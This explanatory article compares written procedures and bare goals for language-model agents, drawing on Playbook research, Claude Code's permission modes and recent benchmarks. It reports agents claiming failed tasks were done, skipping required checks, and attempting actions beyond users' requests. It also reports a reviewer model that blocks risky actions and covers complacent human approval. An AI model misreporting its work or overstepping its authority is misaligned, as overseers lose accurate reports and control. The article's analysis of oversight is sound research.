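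| Saved playbook: Cognition's data-science tutorial | Five sections, an 80:20 split of the data, and a ban on overwriting the notebook | The machine-learning model and the variables to plot | The user before a session; authorised colleagues for the shared library |
| Editable plan: Claude Code | The usual block on editing code before approval | The content of the plan | The user, and Claude when the user asks for changes |
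| Self-written playbook: ACE | The format of entries and the method of merging them | The content of the entries | The agent, though people can read and remove entries |

ACE automates the kind of correction that NASA could have made by hand to its preset weights for a lavatory fire. An agent's corrections depend on the quality of its feedback, however, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute a playbook. For example, a shop's agent might learn to give refunds to customers who are not entitled to them, because those customers also say thank you.

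### Where developers cite research on delegation

None of the developers' guides described above cites Miller or Parasuraman, and Cognition's use of the word "playbook" is no evidence of a link to SIFT's product. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, does cite older research. It cites Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone on delegation to software agents, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over, and a 1993 paper on complacency that Parasuraman co-wrote. It cites no paper with Miller as first author, and none with Sheridan, who drew up the ten-level scale of automation. The comparison below with Playbook plays therefore does not come from these developers or researchers.

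### A shared text instead of a shared task model

In the 2002 Playbook, the operator's screen and the planner both used "ingress" to refer to the same entry in the task model. A skill's author and the agent share only the skill's text, so the model may interpret an instruction like "check the order" differently from what the author meant.

Free text has advantages too. The early Playbook could not accept goals or things to avoid as orders, whereas Cognition's format has a section for each. "Specifications" describes what should be true when the agent finishes, and "Forbidden Actions" lists what it must never do. Language models also start with more of the shared background that Miller called the backplane, so a shop doesn't need to explain that the refund goes to the customer, not the courier.

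A written prohibition only influences the model. A planner that accepted prohibitions would never return a route through a forbidden valley, while an agent might overlook or misread the instruction. Developers who need certainty have to enforce the limit outside the model. Claude Code has "deny rules", which block a tool whatever else the user has allowed.

### Checking whether the plan can work

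The Playbook planner calculated before takeoff whether the aircraft had enough fuel. A language-model agent often discovers that its plan won't work only when a step fails. This does little harm if the step is a database lookup, but more if the agent has already promised the customer money.

The tools for writing skills do little to catch such problems early. The Agent Skills validator checks the header and the naming rules, so a skill that depends on a database the company has shut down would still pass.

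Cognition's data-science playbook has a gap of the kind a formal planner can catch. Its procedure has the agent evaluate a machine-learning model "using the metric specified by the user", but its list of what is needed from the user includes only a dataset and a task. If the user does not name a metric, the agent has to ask for one or pick one. In the Airfield Denial interface, a missing target would have been an empty field that the operator had to fill.

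Tomašev and colleagues call planning by language models "brittle", although the study they cite dates from 2023 and models have improved greatly since. Their remedy is for a person or agent to delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and to split any task that is too hard to verify into smaller ones.

Developers can also restore formal checks. A workflow can stop at a failed check, and a skill can include a script that tests whether an order qualifies for a refund. The script returns the same result for the same order, but like the Playbook's planner, it covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

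### Setting the agent's authority

Agents now offer more control over authority than the early Playbooks, which mostly kept it constant. Claude Code has six permission modes, several of which resemble Miller's levels:

- In Manual mode, Claude asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This is Approval authority.
- In "accept edits" mode, it changes files in the working folder without asking, and the user can review the changes afterwards. For those edits, this is close to Inform.
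- In "bypass permissions" mode, it does almost everything without asking, which is close to Full. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated environments.

Claude's auto mode has no counterpart in Miller's scheme. A second model reviews Claude's actions and blocks some of them, such as those that go beyond the user's request. This reviewer is neither the supervisor nor the subordinate, and the user may never see which actions it allowed. Auto mode is the default on three of Anthropic's subscription plans.

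The user changes the mode with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and asking Claude in the chat to change it has no effect. In this respect Claude Code is adaptable automation. When approving a plan, the user also decides how much authority Claude has for the work that follows, by choosing whether to review each edit or let Claude continue in auto mode.

These settings mostly apply to kinds of action, such as editing a file, whereas Miller attached authority to subtasks such as Fly-to-Target. A shop could easily require approval for every refund, but to require it only for late returns, somebody would have to build that distinction into the tools. Requiring approval for everything also has a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking closely.

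### Reporting failure

The Playbook's planner was required to report failure, whereas Anthropic's guide says only that agents can pause for a person when something blocks progress. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on its asking. Anyone writing a skill therefore has to put the requirement to report failure in the instructions.

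Even then, the report comes from the model whose work is in doubt. A planner reports a fuel shortage because it has calculated one, but an agent can describe a failed task as finished. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and that an agent trained to follow instructions may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request.

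One proposal is for the delegator and the agent to agree in advance on how often the agent reports progress. Under the same proposal, software could automatically reassign a failed step that was reversible, but would have to stop or call a person if the step was critical and irreversible. This would make reporting part of the system's design, as it was in the Playbook.

### One refund, three kinds of instruction

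Suppose the cracked kettle cost £40 and arrived 35 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The shop could give its agent only the goal "Resolve this customer's complaint." Tomašev and colleagues call this *open-ended delegation*, where the agent may break down the objective and pursue its own subgoals. The agent could refund the money, send a new kettle, offer store credit or refuse. It would apply the 30-day rule only if it found the rule and thought it mattered.

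The shop could instead add limits: "Resolve this complaint, but refund no more than £50 without asking me, and only to the card that paid." The agent still chooses the method. If the limits exist only in the prompt, they work only if the model follows them.

The refund tool can enforce them more firmly. Anthropic advises developers to design tools that make mistakes harder to make. Its own coding agent got file locations wrong until the developers required a complete path every time. A refund tool could accept only an order number, look up the price and card itself, and reject anything over £50.

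In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool "always ask", but in some permission modes Claude Code can approve the call before it reaches the developer's own approval step.

Finally, the shop could write a procedure, using Cognition's headings. It would need an order number from the user, and the steps might be:

1. Look up the order and confirm that the customer's name matches.
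2. Check that nobody has already refunded it.
3. If the order arrived more than 30 days ago, pass the case to a person and stop.
4. Refund the price to the original card.
5. Email the customer to confirm the amount.

The specification would be one refund of the correct amount, and the forbidden action would be promising money before step 4 succeeds. A last line would require the agent to stop if any step fails and report the failure. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues call *atomic execution*, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task.

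The table shows what each instruction permits or requires. An actual model might behave differently.

| Situation | Bare goal | Goal with limits | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived 35 days ago | The agent decides whether the deadline matters | The agent may refund it, because £40 is under the limit | The agent passes the case to a person |
| The kettle was a gift, and the recipient complains | The agent may pay the recipient or the buyer | The agent may refund the buyer or replace the kettle | The names don't match, so the agent stops and reports |
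| The kettle arrived last week and caught fire | The agent may treat it as a safety problem | The agent may treat it as a safety problem | The agent refunds £40 and sends an email |

The procedure handles the late return and the gift most predictably. It does worst with the fire, because every step succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to warn anyone that the kettles may be dangerous. The agent might give a warning anyway, since, unlike the 2002 planner, it can recognise a hazard that the procedure's author forgot. But the shop would be relying on the model to go beyond its instructions.

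Developers can combine these approaches. Anthropic's guide gives refund requests as an example of *routing*, in which a model or other classifier sorts messages and sends each kind to its own process. It also describes customer support as a natural fit for more open-ended agents. A shop could send ordinary refunds to the procedure and everything else to a person or to an agent with a broader goal. The classifier would then choose the play, as a Playbook operator does, and it could also choose the wrong one. For example, it could send "My kettle caught fire and I want my money back" to the ordinary refund procedure, even though the message also reports a fire.

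## Do language-model agents work better from a written procedure or from a goal alone?

Agents usually do better with a written procedure than with a goal alone if the procedure fits the task and is up to date. They can do worse if it fits only roughly or describes an older version of their tools. In most controlled tests, the researchers supplied a suitable procedure for each task, so the results don't show the effect of a poorly fitting or outdated one.

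### What a well-chosen procedure adds

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 tasks from eight fields, including financial filings, intrusion detection and laboratory analysis. Agents attempted the tasks with and without skills, which had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer. Test scripts marked the results. The study covered 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools.

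Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6), where training already covers more of the usual methods.

The average probably overstates the benefit of procedures in ordinary work. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark contains too few such tasks. The researchers also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

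How much a written procedure, or skill, helps an agent depends on its length and on who writes it. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while exhaustive ones added 0.7. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills.

More precise procedures also help. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested DeepSeek V3.2 on SOP-Bench, a set of more than 2,000 business tasks with procedures written by experts. The model got 61 percent right with the original procedures and 83 percent right after they rewrote the procedures to name the tool for each step, the decision thresholds and the exceptions.

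### When the procedure does not suit the task

In *SkillsBench*, agents passed 13 of the 87 tasks less often with skills than without them. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of each task's 54 runs per condition, so chance could explain some of these losses. The agents' logs are better evidence that skills can do harm. In them, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or led the agent to software it couldn't debug.

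Written procedures may hurt performance most on easy tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on operations research problems, expert-written skills raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on hard tasks from 17.7 to 21.5 percent but lowered it on easy tasks from 62.5 to 59.8 percent. These are small differences from one model. The effect also depends on the agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that the same skills helped some set-ups and hurt others on 37 percent of tasks.

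Developers also write standing instructions for a whole software project. These files resemble general orders more than plays, because an agent reads them for every task and nobody chooses them for a particular job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that four coding agents generally followed the files, took more steps and cost more to run, but their success rates did not change significantly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the extra cost at roughly 20 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness, although its test on three projects could have missed an improvement of up to 10 or 15 points.

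*EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) comes closest to comparing foreseen tasks with unforeseen ones. Its agent, running on the small model gpt-5-mini, looked up economic figures on official websites. A larger model had turned 50 successful searches into procedures, with blanks for details such as the date and currency.

The researchers first gave the agent the right procedure for 100 new versions of those searches. Its success rate rose from 41.0 to 49.3 percent, and on the tasks it completed both with and without the procedure, it needed about two fewer steps with it. They then tested it on 360 tasks, of which 210 had no matching procedure in the library.

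| What the agent received | Success with a match in the library | Success with no match | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal alone | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| One procedure that it could ignore | 46.0% | 11.4% | 25.8% |
| The five that looked most relevant | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| All 50 procedures | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

When no procedure matched the task, the agent did worse with a roughly similar one than with no procedure, even though its instructions allowed it to ignore it. In some runs, the procedure kept the agent on the wrong web page after it had stopped making progress. An operator who calls a poorly fitting play can get stuck in the same way.

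Based on the results for one optional procedure, the gain on matching tasks would outweigh the loss on the others only if nearly three-quarters of all tasks matched the procedure. The evidence for the loss is tentative because the agent tried each task once and the result was barely statistically significant (p = .043). A stronger model might also be better at recognising when a procedure doesn't apply.

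Agents have more trouble finding the right procedure as a library grows. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), agents picked the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64 percent of the time from a library of 256. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, therefore regard tests with hand-picked skills as an upper bound on how much skills help in practice. They plan to test current models choosing from an installed library, but have not yet published results.

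### When the procedure is out of date

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it. Six models worked with a simple calendar, task list and mail program. In one case, an agent learned to enter a meeting's participants in a field called "attendees", which the researchers then renamed "guests". The calendar still accepted requests with the old name but stored the meeting without participants.

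The researchers also changed the meaning of some numbers, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, without explaining them in the documentation. Agents new to the tool succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with valid experience and 23 percent for those with outdated experience.

With complete documentation, new agents succeeded on 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but agents with outdated experience succeeded on only 26 to 49 percent. These agents rarely consulted the documentation before acting, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user that the task was done.

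The agents had mostly learned these methods themselves, but the same failure appeared when they worked from saved skills. The test was deliberately harsh because the tools gave no error message, whereas much real software would reject the old field name and alert the agent. Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent read back the stored result helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

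### All the steps at once, or one at a time?

An agent can reach the right answer without following the procedure. In the part of SOP-Bench that involves checking business customers, Schabert and Peters found that 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the required checks. A bank that has to prove it made those checks could not use such answers.

To address this, they released the procedure one step at a time, waiting for the agent to report before releasing the next step. They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, using four models and 15,475 trials. The share of runs in which the agent used at least half of the expected tools rose from between 76 and 95 percent, depending on the model, to between 95 and 99 percent. The smallest model's rate of correct answers backed by the procedure also rose by 6.5 percentage points. The three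 larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead in the full procedure or use it to correct themselves.

The rise in adherence depends partly on that lenient measure. Under a stricter measure that required every expected tool, two of the larger models followed the procedure less often when they received it one step at a time.

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, also found that the model did better when it could see the whole procedure. With the full procedure in its prompt, the model failed in 11.5 percent of travel-booking conversations, 0.5 percent of technical-support conversations and 5 percent of insurance-claims conversations. When separate software directed it at each turn, it failed in 24, 9 and 17 percent. A language model judged the conversations, so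 these rates are not comparable with the accuracy scores on SOP-Bench.

Both studies suggest that a capable model does better when it can see the whole plan, as football players can. Neither tested agents given only a goal, so they offer evidence on how to present a procedure but not on whether to use one.

### The case for a goal alone

Newer models can complete much longer tasks without step-by-step direction. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks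 could not reliably measure anything longer.

Nobody could write down every step of such a task in advance, and a goal needs updating less often than a procedure. If a shop replaces its payment software, it has to rewrite a list of buttons to press but can keep the instruction "Refund customers whose goods arrive broken."

METR did not also test the models with a procedure for the same tasks, so its estimates do not show that procedures have become useless. In *SkillsBench*, GPT-5.5 scored highest both with and without skills, and skills still raised its score by 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in another. Models released since then may gain less. Tests of them would have to include specialised work, where a model that can work for a long time may still not know the method.

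### Does editing the plan first help?

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research prototype in which users can edit the agent's plan. It offers three hypotheses about why letting users correct the plan could help: they can add what they know, they may plan better than the agent, and they can follow its work more easily afterwards.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested language-model agents with 248 people on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

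Editing the plan helped with a currency task in which one step combined two transactions and the agent carried out only one of them. The agent never completed this task correctly for people who couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded for 10 to 13 percent of those who could. But editing made a correct plan for setting alarms worse. Among people who left the execution to the agent, success fell from 95 percent without editing to 75 percent with it.

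Across all six tasks, people who could intervene at both stages succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who could intervene at neither, not a significant difference. Those who could intervene at both stages also reported a higher mental load. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so the results are better evidence of how people handle plans than of how current agents perform.

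Editing did not make people better at judging when to trust a plan. Among those who couldn't edit, 81 to 97 percent trusted the three good plans, depending on the plan, but only 3 to 21 percent distrusted the three flawed ones. People seem to have trusted almost any plausible plan, much as some airline pilots kept a poor route the computer had suggested.

The researchers' measure of trust is rather strict, though. One of the "flawed" plans led to the right result 78 percent of the time when the agent ran it unaided, so trusting it was reasonable. A good plan for a trip to Japan led to the right result only 6 percent of the time, because the agent chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Editing the plan could not raise that rate, but correcting the agent's actions raised it to 23 percent.

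People may review a plan more carefully than a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to act. Users may not have spotted real faults in the plans they rejected, and most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, the difference fits the idea behind plays, that people can supervise plans more easily than single actions.

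### How much freedom do users give?

Users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns versus 5 percent for newer users.

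Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In Miller's terms, these users moved from Approval to Override authority. The figures could also reflect differences between people who keep using the product and people who stop. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt.

Having a person approve every action is a weak safeguard. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits complacency. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage.

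In auto mode, the reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company ran this test on its own product. The comparison also omits how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that the remaining 11 percent would still have gone through.

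### The case for limits

Agents have also exceeded the authority people gave them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted actions inside the company that went well beyond what users had asked for, and that auto mode had stopped those actions.

The company also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These percentages do not apply to ordinary sessions, because the sample contained only flagged ones. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

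A written procedure might make such actions less likely, but the procedure experiments did not test this. Schabert and Peters measured adherence by whether an agent had used the expected tools, so an agent could pass and still do something nobody had asked for. Limits built into the tools, such as a cap on refunds, protect more directly and work equally well with a goal or a procedure.

### Do agents and plays show the same pattern?

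On foreseen tasks, procedures more clearly helped agents than plays helped operators, because *SkillsBench* included runs without any procedure, whereas NASA's ground-station and tablet studies gave plays to every operator. Plays mainly helped operators act faster, while procedures mainly helped agents finish tasks they would otherwise have failed.

There is little evidence on unforeseen tasks in either case. NASA's scripted emergencies all had a suitable play, and the loss in *EconSkills* came from one small model. Still, that loss is a reason not to assume that an agent will improvise when a procedure doesn't fit.

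Checking takes work in both cases, but software can do more of it for agents. Reading back a stored calendar entry, for example, uses extra computing but none of the user's time. A person still has to judge results that software cannot mark, such as whether a shop's disputed refund was fair. *SkillsBench* and *EconSkills* used automatic marking, so their gains do not account for the time a person would spend judging such results.
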